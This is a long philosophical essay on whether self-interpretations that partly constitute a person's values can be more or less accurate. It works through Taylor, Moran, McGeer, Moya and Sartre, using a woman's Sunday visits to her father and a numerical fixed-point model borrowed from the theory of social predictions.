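# Whether self-interpretations that partly constitute values can be more or less accurate

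## How a description can shape a value and still be wrong about it

A self-interpretation is a person's own understanding of what she feels, wants or values. The philosopher Charles Taylor and others have held that this understanding not only describes her feelings and values but, once she accepts it, becomes part of what they are. If her description helps to make the value, however, it is unclear what the description could get right or wrong about it.

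A woman drives to her father's house every Sunday. For years she would have said that she goes for the lunch and out of habit. Then one evening, while explaining to a friend why she can't come away for a weekend, she finds herself saying for the first time that she wants to know her father properly while there is still time. This strikes her as true, and it changes her visits over the following months. She asks him about a brother whom nobody in the family mentions, and she stays longer after lunch. When she does skip a Sunday, she feels that she has neglected something. By the spring the description clearly fits her, but it is much harder to tell whether it fitted her when she first said it.

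### Wants, values and articulation

She merely wanted the lunch, and would have had no reason to reproach herself if she had stopped wanting it. But she would think less of herself if she stopped caring about knowing her father. Taylor calls this second kind of attitude strong evaluation, and he developed the concept from an idea of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. For Frankfurt, a person has a second-order desire when she wants to have a certain desire. Taylor's *What is human agency?* (1985, online 2012) opens with Frankfurt's suggestion that the capacity for such desires distinguishes persons from other agents.

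Taylor then distinguishes two ways in which people evaluate their desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates them with someone who is eating an ice cream on a beach when a child starts to drown. This person can choose between vanilla and strawberry by what he feels like eating. But he ranks the desire to save the child as worthier than the desire to finish his ice cream, and he would rather be someone who has the worthier desire. The difference is clearest when a desire lapses. He would not have to explain losing his taste for vanilla, but if he stopped caring about drowning people, he could not attribute it to mood. Meijer quotes Taylor's remark that people who stopped feeling such demands "would be shown up as insensitive or brutish or morally perverse". A value, in this sense, is something a person considers worth wanting, so that ceasing to want it would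 count as a failing.

In *Sources of the Self* (1989) Taylor added that strong evaluations are valid independently of our desires and choices, and provide standards for judging both. This is compatible with the thought that a person's words help to make her values what they are, because whether it is worth wanting to know one's father is a different question from whether this woman holds it to be worth wanting. If Taylor is right, nothing she says to a friend has any bearing on the first question. But her words may help determine the answer to the second, because that question is about her.

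Taylor calls what she did that evening articulation, which means putting into words a value or feeling that was unclear before. He contrasts it with simple description in a passage that the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2022) quotes in *Groping nervously towards the expression of inner life*. Calling a table brown or a line of mountains jagged doesn't change them or make them any more or less visible. But an articulation starts from something unformed or confused, and it "does not leave its object unchanged".

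Scripter (2013) complains in *Moral Articulacy* that Taylor leaves the notion of articulation itself "woefully under-articulated", and he is right on at least one point. Taylor writes in the passage that an articulation shapes "our sense of what we desire", which could mean that the desire changes, or only that the person now sees it better. The second reading would raise no puzzle, since a person can come to see a desire better without changing it.

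Taylor had already claimed more than that in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971). He argues there that the social sciences can't do without interpretation, because the things they study already contain it. His example is shame, a response to something shameful or humiliating that makes a person want to hide. Hiding in shame differs from hiding from an armed pursuer, but one can explain the difference only by mentioning shame again. The feeling, the situation and the response can be explained only in terms of one another. To feel shame, a person has to interpret her situation in a certain way, and the interpretations open to her depend on the distinctions available in her language. When people learn finer distinctions, such as that between a deferential manner and a mildly mocking one, the range of what they can feel and mean also changes. Taylor concludes that no structure of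 meanings for a person exists independently of her interpretation of them.

This is the claim of partial constitution, that an accepted self-interpretation is part, but not all, of what makes a value or feeling what it is. The idea is older than Taylor, whose *Self-interpreting animals* (1985, online 2012) traces it through Dilthey, Heidegger, Gadamer and Habermas. He concedes at the outset that, despite all this discussion, the question of what the thesis means and how one could show it may not have been answered. In the woman's case, the claim is roughly that by the spring, her wanting to know her father includes her seeing the Sundays as chances that will run out. Without that understanding, she would only have a liking for lunch, which is a different value.

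### Three claims that do not fit together

The difficulty about truth now takes a sharper form. Each of the following claims is plausible by itself.

1. A self-interpretation is accurate only if it matches a fact that is independent of it.
2. An accepted self-interpretation partly constitutes the value that it describes.
3. Some accepted self-interpretations are more accurate than others.

The three claims cannot all be true. The second implies that once the woman has accepted her sentence, no fact about what she values is independent of it. Given the first claim, the sentence then has nothing to match. The same is true of every other sentence she might have accepted about her values, so none of them is more accurate than the rest, and the third claim is false. Any two of the claims are compatible, but rejecting any one of them has drawbacks.

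If we give up the second claim, we have to say that the woman's value was complete all along and she only found a label for it. This surely happens sometimes. But anyone who says it always happens must treat everything that followed (the questions about the brother, the new unease at a missed Sunday) as the effects of better information about an unchanged state. They must also explain why people who learn a richer vocabulary for their feelings so often seem to develop richer feelings.

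Giving up the third claim has worse consequences. If a friend told the woman "you're flattering yourself, you go for the lunch", the remark could be neither correct nor incorrect. People could not deceive themselves about their values or gradually get clearer about them, because there would be nothing to get clearer about. Jean-Paul Sartre came close to accepting these consequences when he denied that a feeling exists as a fact before the person acts on it, but most people would find them hard to live with. Facts about a person that hold whatever she thinks of herself do little to avoid the problem. *Human agents as strong evaluators*, a study of Taylor's view, points out that human beings remain self-interpreting animals and strong evaluators even if they hold theories of themselves that deny it. This limits how far self-interpretation can reach, but the limit concerns what all human beings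 share, while the friend's remark was about one woman's reasons for what she does on Sundays.

The remaining option is to reject or weaken the first claim. Anyone who does so has to explain what makes a description accurate or inaccurate when it has helped to create what it describes.

Taylor took this last approach in 1971. He rejected two simple models of how words for feelings relate to feelings. On the correspondence model, the words mark distinctions among feelings that would exist without them. Taylor objected that a powerful novel may give a reader a picture of an emotion she had not been aware of, and that afterwards no neat line separates her greater ability to identify the emotion from her altered ability to feel it. On the opposite model, "thinking makes it so". He objected that people can't make just any new definition of themselves stick, even when they try, and that others may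 judge a definition someone gladly adopts to be inauthentic, in bad faith or wrong-headed. Those judgements may be mistaken, but his point is that it makes sense to make them.

He stays between the two models because self-knowledge gives support to both. People do become lucid about themselves, and we admire them for it, which favours the correspondence model. But becoming lucid about oneself is a moral change, and so "it changes the object known". Error about oneself also changes its object, because it is a kind of repression or self-delusion as well as a false belief, and this affects the quality of what the person feels.

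So Taylor keeps the second and third claims. The 1971 essay offers general guidance more than a test for what makes one self-interpretation better than another. The interpreter considers what a person says about herself alongside the behaviour that surrounds it, and tries to replace a confused and partly mistaken reading with a correct one that makes sense of both. He can support his reading only with further readings, and Taylor thinks it is a mistake to ask for firmer proof. Taylor also recognises that if the new reading is clearer than the person's own, adopting it would change her behaviour. A good interpretation is therefore "crucially out of phase" with what it explains, and may stop being true of her once she believes it.

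### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists and political scientists faced the same problem in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to self-fulfilling prophecies, and it seemed possible that nobody could publish a correct prediction about people who read predictions. Two papers from 1954 set out to refute this. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) analyzes the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon's paper analyzes the effect of polls on elections.

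Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates the shared idea. Let P be the published prediction and p the outcome. Since people react to the prediction, the outcome is a function of it, p = R(P). A published prediction is correct if it equals the outcome it leads to, so the forecaster needs a fixed point of R, which is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*.

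In an invented election, a candidate would get 60% of the vote if no poll were published. Some of her supporters relax when they see her ahead, so she loses a fifth of a point for every point a published poll puts her above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets 58%. His figure was right as a private forecast, but publishing it made it wrong. If he publishes 58.3% instead, she loses about 1.7 points and gets 58.3%, so his forecast is correct even though it changed the result.

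Such a figure must exist if small changes in the announcement make only small changes in the result. Vote shares lie between 0 and 100%, so if the pollster announces 0, the result can't be below his figure, and if he announces 100, it can't be above it. Somewhere in that range, the announcement and the result must be equal. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is more general and covers several quantities at once. It requires that the quantities have bounds and that the functions relating them are continuous, meaning they have no jumps.

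These conditions guarantee that a correct public prediction exists, but the forecaster may still be unable to find it. As Palacio-Vera stresses, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe him, and he may never know it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question for markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

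Even so, the election example shows that the first of the three claims conflates two kinds of independence. A fact can be independent of a description because the description doesn't influence it, or because the description doesn't fully determine it. The pollster's 60% figure influenced the result and was still wrong. Accuracy seems to require only that something besides the description helps determine the fact, so that the description can be wrong.

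### A value with a number on it

The idea can be applied to values as an illustration, though nobody has measured a value this way, and a single number for a value's strength is a gross simplification. The woman's sentence was as much about what she wanted from the Sundays as about how much she wanted it, and the number leaves out what she wanted. It does preserve the relation between a description and something that changes when a person accepts that description.

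Let the strength of a value run from 0 to 1, and let accepting a description pull the strength part of the way towards it:

new strength = 0.7 × old strength + 0.3 × described strength

Suppose the woman valued knowing her father at 0.2 that evening, and her sentence described the value as 0.8. Its new strength is 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38. Her description nearly doubled the value but still overstates it by 0.42.

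The comparison with forecasts is imperfect because a poll influences an election from outside, whereas Taylor claims that the self-interpretation is part of the value. (The philosopher Richard Moran has pressed the question of what "constitutes" can mean here.) But the formula can also fit Taylor's claim if the 0.3 stands for the share of the value that consists in how she understands it, and the 0.7 for everything else in it, such as what she does on a Sunday when she is tired, or how she feels when he rings. With her understanding at 0.8 and the rest at 0.2, the total is 0.38, as before. Similarly, if someone votes yes and announces that the vote was unanimous, her own vote is part of the result, but the announcement may still be false. So a self-interpretation can help to constitute a value and still misdescribe the whole, as long as it is only part of that value.

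The two readings give different results if she goes on believing what she said. If acceptance causes the value to change, each renewed acceptance starts where the last one left off and closes three tenths of the remaining gap. The strength rises from 0.38 to 0.51 and then to 0.59, while the gap shrinks from 0.42 to 0.29 and then to 0.21. After ten rounds the gap is below 0.02, and her description is almost true. If acceptance is instead a component of the value, repeating it adds nothing, because her understanding has already been counted. The strength stays at 0.38 until her habits and feelings change as well. Real cases are presumably a mixture. The woman's questions about her uncle were new behaviour, so they would have contributed to the other 0.7, which depends on her habits and feelings.

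Where the gap does shrink, the description's accuracy depends on when one assesses it. The description was off by 0.6 from the value she had before she spoke, by 0.42 from the value just after she accepted it, and by almost nothing a year later. A friend who called it false that evening and a friend who calls it true in the spring need not disagree. Its eventual accuracy is no sign of insight, because with enough repetition the same formula would have brought her close to 0.5 if she had said 0.5, and close to 0 if she had said that she cared nothing for him.

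A self-consistent description is one that is still true after the person has accepted it and been changed by it. It plays the same role for a value as P* does for an election. Under the formula, the only description that is self-consistent after a single acceptance is 0.2, the value's original strength. If she describes that strength correctly, it doesn't change. The formula therefore doesn't capture what Taylor had in mind, since on his view even the correct description changes the person who arrives at it.

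A cruder rule comes closer. Suppose that if she describes the value as 0.5 or above, the visits, the questions and the guilt follow, and it settles at 0.9. If she describes it as below 0.5, the whole thing becomes just lunch, and it settles at 0.1. An accurate report of the old strength can then become inaccurate once she accepts it. If the strength was 0.2 and she says so, it drops to 0.1. Most descriptions are still wrong. Someone who puts the value at 0.6, for example, ends up at 0.9 and has understated it by 0.3. But two descriptions, 0.9 and 0.1, turn out to be exactly true.

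This rule has a jump in it, so the theorem behind the 1954 results does not apply, and a self-consistent description was not guaranteed. If we reverse the rule, so that a high description leads to a low value and a low description to a high value, no self-consistent description exists. For example, a person might ease off as soon as she thinks of herself as patient and try harder as soon as she thinks of herself as impatient, so that no settled opinion of her own patience would stay true.

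The case with two has a parallel in bank runs, which Palacio-Vera uses as an example of a situation where everyone does what they expect the others to do, so that expectations fulfil themselves. He finds that a correct public prediction is possible there, provided that people fully believe it, even where no correct private prediction was possible. The outcome is open until somebody credible makes a public prediction, which then comes true.

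If the woman is like that, she could have told her friend that she goes for the lunch, and by the spring this would have been true. What she did say would have become true as well. Her later behaviour would have matched whichever description she gave, so it can't rank them. Her old strength of 0.2 was nearer to 0.1, but using it would rank the two descriptions as reports on a state that either would change, and she wanted to know what she values now. The hard form of the puzzle is that accuracy rules out every description except these two but doesn't rank them. If one is still the better understanding of herself, something other than its fit with the resulting value must make it so.

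## A failing marriage and a sinful pride: when self-descriptions make themselves true

Whether a self-interpretation can be inaccurate depends a good deal on what Taylor means when he says that it "constitutes" a feeling. Richard Moran examines the word in *Making Up Your Mind*, the second chapter of *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starting from a passage that Taylor published in 1981. In that passage, Taylor again denies that a description of a feeling depicts something independent of it. When someone comes to see that her feeling of guilt was false, or that her love was self-deluded, the feeling itself changes. Taylor concludes that our understanding of such emotions is "constitutive of the emotion", which therefore can't be a fully independent object.

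Moran agrees that a person's opinion of her own guilt matters to it in a way that nobody else's does. But he thinks Taylor and his opponents both wrongly assume that this special role leaves no room for ordinary facts about what she feels, which she could get wrong. Moran wants to keep both the special role and the facts. People struggle to be honest with themselves and know that they may fail, and they couldn't make sense of that effort if they thought that settling on an answer would make it true.

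The word "constitutes" could stand for any of four claims. They are easiest to compare for a single emotion, such as envy:

- A person can be envious only if she has the concepts that envy involves.
- She can be envious only if she thinks of herself as envious.
- If she thinks of herself as envious, that is enough to make her envious.
- If she comes to think of herself as envious, that is enough to make some difference to her emotional state, though she may not be envious.

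### Having the concepts

The claim about concepts is the easiest to accept. Moran imagines someone who can think of his emotions only as feeling good or feeling not so good. This man lacks many of the feelings that a person with Henry James's vocabulary has, rather than merely failing to notice them in himself. Similarly, someone who sees no difference between shame and embarrassment isn't a good candidate for either, whereas someone who can't tell a heart murmur from heartburn may well have one or the other. This is because shame and envy are ways of seeing the world, and seeing the world in a particular way takes particular concepts. In the same way, we start to doubt that a child is sorting blocks by colour if we find that he only separates light blocks from dark ones, or that he ignores the colour of everything except blocks.

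Taylor's 1971 argument about shame supports this claim but, on its own, no stronger one. It doesn't follow that people who draw finer distinctions apply them to themselves correctly. A sophisticated vocabulary may coexist with chronic illusions about oneself, as Moran points out, and may even contribute to them.

The claim that an envious person must think of herself as envious is much less plausible, since it implies that nobody can be envious without knowing it. Envy does seem to require certain thoughts, for instance that a colleague has the post she wanted and that his having it makes her look small. But she can think all this without ever thinking the word "envy". So the requirements for envy don't make it hard to see how she could be wrong about herself. The difficulty has to come from what her self-interpretation can bring about by itself.

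### The marriage and the sulk

Some descriptions do make themselves true. Moran's main example is a marriage rather than a feeling. If someone sees his marriage as a failure, then to that extent it is one, because no marriage is happy when one partner regards it as a mistake or a trap. He may be exaggerating, but he can't be simply wrong. Moran notices that people exploit this. A chronically dissatisfied husband can always retreat to his complaint, because he knows that nobody can refute it by pointing out how things really are. He sulks until his partner gives in and agrees that the marriage is a failure, and by then his behavior has turned a partial truth into almost the whole truth. In a footnote, Moran warns against inferring, as such a person is tempted to, that he must be right because he can't be simply mistaken.

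The opposite self-descriptions don't make themselves true. A husband who considers his marriage a success may have a miserable wife, and someone who considers himself wholehearted about his work may be deceiving himself. Moran explains this by saying that wholeheartedness is a complete state and ambivalence a partial one. A person is wholehearted only if she has no contrary thoughts, conscious or unconscious, so a single one makes her ambivalent, however many confident thoughts she also has.

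Suppose we could list all of a person's doubts about her work. She is wholehearted if the list is empty and ambivalent otherwise. The thought "I'm ambivalent about this" is itself a kind of doubt, so thinking it adds an entry and makes the thought true, even if the list was empty before. Thinking "I'm wholehearted about this" removes nothing. It follows logically that she can think her way into ambivalence but not out of it. Moran writes that for this sort of self-constitution "the only possible direction is downwards".

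He adds that this is less depressing than it sounds, because her ambivalence may go no deeper than a passing thought. The asymmetry arises only because we call someone ambivalent if she has any doubt and unambivalent only if she has none. If "ambivalent" meant having doubts at least half the time, calling herself ambivalent would not be enough to make her so. Even with the usual meaning, the description guarantees only that she is minimally ambivalent, and she can still be badly wrong about how ambivalent she is.

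Moran also counts mistrust among the self-fulfilling states, but his argument seems weaker there. A woman who mistrusts her husband has doubts about him, while her belief that she mistrusts him is about herself. If a therapist persuades her that she mistrusts him, she might still rely on him in everything and never suspect him. Moran limits his claim to certain basic forms of trust, and says that someone who believes she is mistrustful is so at least in being prone to such thoughts. This is plausible for a small child's trust in a parent, which leaves no room for wondering about it. But when the trust is between two adults, the woman's new belief could be false.

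Few values are complete states. The woman who visits her father on Sundays can want to know him properly and still sometimes wonder whether the drive is worth it, so what she told her friend was not the kind of description that makes itself true. If she had come to think that her loyalty to him had limits, and by loyalty she meant unconditional loyalty, the thought would have made itself true, because thinking it already limits her loyalty. The self-fulfilling cases therefore tell us little about how someone could be right or wrong about what she values, except when she holds a value without any reservation.

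### False, and still making a difference

The last of the four claims covers much more of mental life. Moran imagines two people who are grateful to a benefactor. One thinks of his gratitude as simple. The other is more cynical and believes that his gratitude, and perhaps everybody's, is mixed with resentment and aggression towards the benefactor. They will feel, think and act differently, and their gratitude will probably develop differently over the years. A description of them that left out how each man sees his own gratitude would be seriously misleading. Yet either man may be wrong about himself, because believing that his gratitude is simple or resentful doesn't make it so.

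A person's gratitude can survive his belief that it is poisoned. Moran suspects that the opposite view, that the belief would itself poison the gratitude, gets its appeal from states such as wholeheartedness, which a single doubt does destroy.

His other example is a man who thinks his pride is sinful. If there is no such thing as sin, the man's pride isn't sinful, but it is still a different kind of pride from the one he had before he saw it that way. Pride involves seeing something admirable in the things one is proud of, and this man has come to see his wealth, power and beauty as unworthy and their appeal as temptation. His opinion of his pride is also an opinion of those things. But if he despised them steadily and without reservation, it would no longer make sense to call his attitude pride.

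In these cases the man's self-interpretation makes a difference apart from any later effects. When we ask whether someone is grateful, Moran argues, we are asking about his whole orientation towards his benefactor, not about a separate item inside him that could stay the same whatever he thought of it. That orientation includes what he thinks of his own gratitude, so if he changes his mind about his gratitude, his orientation has changed. In this purely logical sense a self-interpretation partly constitutes the attitude it describes, whether the interpretation is true or false.

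So a false self-interpretation can change an attitude and still be false. The numerical model showed this too, but the cynic's case does not depend on numbers. His description is part of his attitude to his benefactor, but it does not determine whether that attitude also includes resentment.

The two examples don't support this result equally well, however. The proud man's mistake is about sin. He may be entirely right about how he regards his wealth, and talking him out of his theology would not correct his account of that. The cynic is mistaken about his own feelings, so his case is the one that matters here. Moran only asks us to imagine that the cynic is wrong and doesn't say how anyone would find out. Presumably we would look at whether he avoids his benefactor or is pleased when his benefactor does well. A determined cynic could explain this evidence away by calling his pleasure a cover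 for something worse.

### Naming a feeling and believing something about it

Taylor clearly has more in mind than this logical point. He writes that new formulations can "frequently change how we feel" and that our understanding "helps shape the emotion". This is causal language, and Moran observes that something which happens frequently can't be a matter of logic. He thinks the phenomenon looks mysterious largely because Taylor and others conflate the logical claim with the causal one, which makes it seem as if a person could transform a feeling merely by renaming it.

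Moran quotes Taylor as denying that we can change our emotions arbitrarily by giving them different names, but Taylor's choice of verbs keeps inviting this misunderstanding. He speaks of interpreting, describing or articulating a feeling, or of seeing it in a certain way, and consistently avoids the word "believe". People can describe things in a certain way for all sorts of reasons. A student can describe a Vermeer as a Rembrandt as an exercise for her teacher, and may learn something from it, without changing her mind about who painted the picture. She can't believe that it is a Rembrandt as an exercise, because the only reasons for believing something are reasons for thinking it true. Similarly, describing her own state in a new way doesn't change it unless she believes the description. The "accepted" in "accepted self-interpretation" therefore has to mean "believed", and nobody can come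 to believe something about herself just by choosing to.

Taylor's example of false guilt looks different in this light. Suppose a woman has felt guilty for years about moving away from her parents, then comes to believe she did nothing wrong. Her guilt gives way to relief, along with some embarrassment at having felt it for so long. Moran accepts that a new emotion has replaced her guilt, but her later opinion doesn't change the fact that what she felt earlier was guilt. That guilt could be affected by other things, but so can everything else in the world.

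Beliefs can affect emotions in this way because emotions are about something. Fear usually fades when the frightened person learns that there is no danger, whereas pain is much less sensitive to what we think of it. A phobia is an irrational exception among fears, because it persists even though the person sincerely denies that there is anything to fear. If a person's feelings are independent of her considered opinion of them, deliberating about what is desirable doesn't change what she desires, and Moran regards this as an impairment. If accurate self-interpretation required such independence, people could be accurate mainly about their phobias and compulsions.

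The replacement account fits guilt better than articulation. When the woman in the first example told her friend why she visits her father, a vague feeling became definite rather than being replaced by a new one. So Moran needs to explain how a person can form an attitude while describing it.

### Finding out what one wants and deciding what to want

He does so by distinguishing two questions that people often ask in the same words. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" may have a definite desire that she is repressing. She is then asking a theoretical question about what she does want, and she answers it by discovering a fact. But she may instead still be choosing between several options, in which case she has no definite desire to discover until she makes up her mind. Making up her mind is how she answers her question, which is a deliberative one about what to want.

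Intentions show the difference most clearly. Someone who doesn't know what she is going to wear usually ends her uncertainty by deciding, not by finding an intention she already had. If she then tells a friend, the friend has evidence about what she will wear, but she herself has an intention, and it would be odd to ask her for evidence for it.

People commonly ask both questions about their feelings. Moran describes a man who never thought he had any particular feelings for a certain woman, but then notices that he is sometimes self-conscious around her and feels something like jealousy when he sees her with certain other people. He infers that he must feel something for her and wonders what to call it. If he asks nothing more, his feeling is likely to be inapt or to become fixed, because he treats it as something that merely happens in him. Moran sees this in Goethe's Werther, who observes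 his own emotions with great subtlety but takes little interest in whether anything in the world warrants them.

A person who asks what to feel has to look outwards. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Moran calls this relation between the two questions transparency. For a desire, the question to consider is whether the thing is worth wanting. A person's attitudes often don't follow her answer, and Moran treats transparency as an ideal that people can fall short of but can't reject altogether. Someone with an irrational fear has to admit that it matters whether there is anything to be afraid of, because otherwise we couldn't make sense of his state as fear.

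According to Moran, articulating a feeling helps to form it when the articulation is part of this kind of deliberation. That seems a fair account of the evening with the friend. The woman was talking about how old her father was and how little she knew of him. She concluded that he was worth knowing, and in reaching that conclusion she formed the wish. The match between her description and her attitude was therefore no coincidence, but she had not created the attitude merely by describing it.

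Moran (2007), in *Replies to Critics*, gives an even simpler example. Someone considers whether to pass on what a reader has said about a friend's manuscript and decides that, on balance, he doesn't want to. Moran comments that "the conclusion I reach is my desire". The person doesn't have to do anything more to bring the desire about.

### From feelings to values

Most of Moran's examples are emotions and beliefs, but the deliberative question suits values at least as well. A person who asks whether something is worth wanting is already asking whether to value it, and if she sincerely concludes that it is worth wanting, she has to that extent come to value it. In this respect values are more like beliefs than emotions, since someone can conclude that there is nothing to fear and still be afraid. But valuing something also involves acting on it and reproaching oneself for neglecting it, and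 concluding that it is worth wanting doesn't guarantee either.

A deliberative answer can therefore go wrong in two ways. First, it may be unwise. If the father is a cruel man who will use the visits to hurt his daughter, she may be mistaken in thinking a closer relationship with him is worth wanting, but her account of what she values could still be perfectly accurate. If this were the only possible fault, deliberative answers could not be inaccurate as self-interpretations.

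However, someone who has decided what to want will normally go on to say that she wants it, and what she says is true or false. Moran discusses a gambler who has vividly imagined the disaster that awaits him at the gaming tables and declares that he isn't going tonight. The decision is wise, but his past resolutions have done little to stop him, and on reflection he has to admit that his friends are right not to believe him. Moran says that the gambler isn't speaking from knowledge, since what he says "is not even true". He can no longer know what he will do by deciding it, so he has to predict it from his record, which his family can probably do better.

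The gambler's false statement was about an action. One night of gambling would not make a statement about his values false, since a man can care about his children's security and still gamble away the rent. But if he did so every week, with no reluctance beforehand or regret afterwards, we would start to doubt that he cared, however sincerely he had concluded that he should. He might be mistaken about what he values even if he is right about what is worth valuing.

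### Descriptions as commitments

Victoria McGeer's rival account, in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority* (2007), starts from this gap between reaching a conclusion and living by it. Like Moran, she holds that people speak with authority about their own minds because they help to form them, rather than because they have a better view of them. But she understands beliefs and desires as complex dispositions to think, speak, feel and act, and a person who has reached a judgement may not yet fully have them. A trainee pilot can know that she should trust her instruments over her bodily sense of position and still find that sense hard to resist under stress. She may need a warning buzzer or a co-pilot's reminders to stick to her conclusion.

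For McGeer, a self-description is partly a commitment. Someone who says she wants to know her father commits herself to speaking and acting accordingly, and other people hold her to it. If her words and deeds don't match, she can retract, apologise, explain, or change what she does, whereas someone who has called a brown table black can only correct the description. This account helps explain why it was hard to say, on the evening with the friend, whether the woman's sentence was accurate. To the extent that it was a commitment, its success depended on what she did over the following months.

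McGeer also judges people who need help with their commitments more kindly than Moran does. She quotes his view that if someone produces a desire in herself by training, by drugs or with the cooperation of friends, she remains passive with respect to it and has in effect inflicted it on herself. McGeer contrasts this with the case of the Reverend Camden Farebrother in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother loves Mary Garth but has pleaded Fred Vincy's case to her, and she will accept Fred only if he gives up his feckless ways. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He doesn't trust himself to resist, so he tells Fred about the temptation, because he can think of no better way to hold himself to his original intention. McGeer finds this admirable and sees no reason to say that the intention is any less his own.

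Moran's later position is closer to hers than one might expect. Replying to a related criticism by Josep Corbí, Moran grants that a person may need external aids, as someone giving up smoking often does, and that there is nothing wrong with using them. But someone who depends on these aids has to wait and see what effect they have, so she can't yet say with first-person authority what her attitude is.

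Even a commitment that someone keeps may rest on a false picture of himself. McGeer's other example from *Middlemarch* is the banker Nicholas Bulstrode, who believes that he is an instrument of God, always reasons from this belief, and acts on his conclusions without struggle. He becomes a fence for stolen goods, a petty tyrant and finally something close to a murderer, but he remains convinced of his righteousness because he can't see his enormous need to be important. McGeer offers him as an objection to Moran, whose ideal is a person whose attitudes follow from her reasoning without further management. In Bulstrode this ease is a symptom of self-deception. He is just as much of a problem for the idea that a self-description succeeds if the person lives up to it, since by his own lights he lives up to his every day. McGeer thinks that people can protect themselves only by learning to see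 themselves as they see others, as people whose conclusions are subject to influences they don't notice. In Moran's terms, they have to keep asking the theoretical question as well.

### What a person brings to her deliberation

In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, Carlos Moya (2006) argues that deliberation can't explain self-knowledge even when everything goes well. He asks how someone knows of a belief she has just reached by deliberating, and constructs an answer from Moran's account of intentional action, on which an agent knows what she is doing in knowing her reason for doing it. But a person's reasons for a belief consist largely of other beliefs. If she must already know that she has these, the account is circular, because it assumes the self-knowledge it was supposed to explain. If she knows of them through earlier deliberation, the same question arises about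 the reasons she used then, and a regress begins.

Moya considers two replies. The first is that she only has to have these other beliefs, without knowing that she has them. He accepts that this may be enough for deliberating, but points out that Moran's own explanation requires the agent to know her reason. The second is that reasons are facts, not beliefs. A person stays at home because it is raining, not because she believes it is. Moya answers that she can use the rain as a reason only if she takes it to be raining, so she must still know what she takes to be the case, which is knowledge of the content of her beliefs.

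The objection concerns how people know their beliefs, and Moran's account of how deliberation changes attitudes can survive it. A woman can change what she feels by thinking about her father even if she couldn't list the considerations that moved her. In earlier replies that Moya quotes, Moran says deliberation isn't meant to produce both a belief and the awareness of it. He also says most beliefs don't come from deliberation, and claims only that people can settle a belief by weighing reasons.

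If deliberation about values works in the same way, there is still something for a self-interpretation to be right or wrong about. When the woman concluded that her father was worth knowing, she relied on other things that mattered to her, perhaps loyalty to her family or a dread of regretting, after he died, that she hadn't known him. Her wish to know him may have been new that evening, but she already had the concerns behind it, and she could be mistaken about which of them persuaded her.

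Moya suspects that Moran gives choice too large a role. He argues that people have most control over their beliefs when they set their will aside and attend to the facts, and he would like Moran to allow a theoretical stance towards oneself that doesn't amount to alienation. *Replies to Critics* doesn't answer Moya, but it does answer Corbí, who had made a similar complaint about the will. Moran responds that ordinary decisions take no effort of will. He also distinguishes two ways of being passive. Someone who has taken a pill just waits for it to work. But someone who lets a passion carry her along because she can't yet tell what sense there is in it is attending to something and trying to get it right, much like someone following a mathematical demonstration step by step.

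Moran adds that some attitudes may not be open to deliberation at all. A person may believe, for example, that his brother is their parents' favourite. He has never put this belief into words and would sincerely deny it, but it shows in how he behaves and what he feels. Moran thinks that when someone's considered opinion conflicts with such a belief, the opinion may well be what needs correcting.

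## Huckleberry Finn and Sartre's student: can feelings correct a self-description?

If a person's considered opinion of herself can itself need correcting, her feelings might help her correct it. The woman who visits her father on Sundays would have reason to doubt what she told her friend if she felt only relief whenever a visit was cancelled. But Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, argued that nobody can consult a feeling in this way, because what a person feels depends on what she goes on to do.

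### The student and his mother

Sartre's example is a pupil who came to him for advice during the war. The young man's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her only consolation. He wanted to avenge his brother by joining the Free French in England, but he knew that his leaving would plunge her into despair. He was sure to help her by staying, whereas if he left he might be stuck indefinitely in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in Algiers. Neither Christian charity nor Kant's rule about treating people as ends settled the matter, since he could cite each in favor of either choice. So he decided to stay if he felt that he loved his mother enough to sacrifice everything else for her, and to leave if he did not.

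Sartre argues that a person can show how strong a feeling is only by acting on it. I may say that I love a friend enough to give up a certain sum of money for him, but I can prove it only by giving up the money. Likewise, the student can say that he loves his mother enough to stay with her only if he has stayed. If he then appeals to his love to justify staying, he is in what Sartre calls a vicious circle. Sartre also cites André Gide's remark that a real feeling is hard to tell from an acted one. For Sartre, deciding that one loves one's mother by staying with her is nearly the same as putting on an act in which one stays. He concludes that "feeling is formed by the deeds that one does" and so can't guide them.

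The first argument is about proof, and something can be true even if a person can't prove it. The student also had some evidence, since he was already living with his mother and found the thought of leaving her hard to bear. The second argument is stronger, but earlier deeds may have already formed a feeling that a person can consult when facing a new decision. Sartre is most convincing on the question the student wanted to settle, whether his love was strong enough for a sacrifice he had not yet made.

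Sartre thinks the student can be wrong about himself. If the student says that he loves his mother enough to stay and then leaves for England, he was wrong, because for Sartre "there is no love apart from the deeds of love". A person's deeds can therefore correct his description of himself, but only after he has done them.

Taylor replied in *What is human agency?* that the example undermines the theory behind it, which he calls the theory of radical choice. On this theory, a person's values rest on a choice that no prior reasons support. Taylor argues that the student's dilemma is terrible only because his mother's need and his country's need both have a claim on him before he chooses. If his choice created those claims, he could end the dilemma at any moment by declaring one of them void. He could also give himself an equally terrible dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream. Taylor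 grants that someone may have to choose between two serious claims when no reason decides between them, but he denies that anyone can create such claims by choosing.

This is right about the example, which would lose its force if the young man didn't already "burn" to avenge his brother. But Sartre does have an answer, because he says in the same lecture that what we call a person's will is usually the result of an earlier and more spontaneous decision. As Varga explains Sartre's view in *Existential choices*, who we are depends largely on a fundamental project, which ultimately rests on a choice that shapes a whole life. Nobody could revoke such a choice just by announcing it, so the student's inability to declare his mother's claim void doesn't prove that he never chose to recognise it. But if Sartre gives this answer, he has to accept that something about the student was settled before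 the student tried to say what he cared about, and that the student could misdescribe it.

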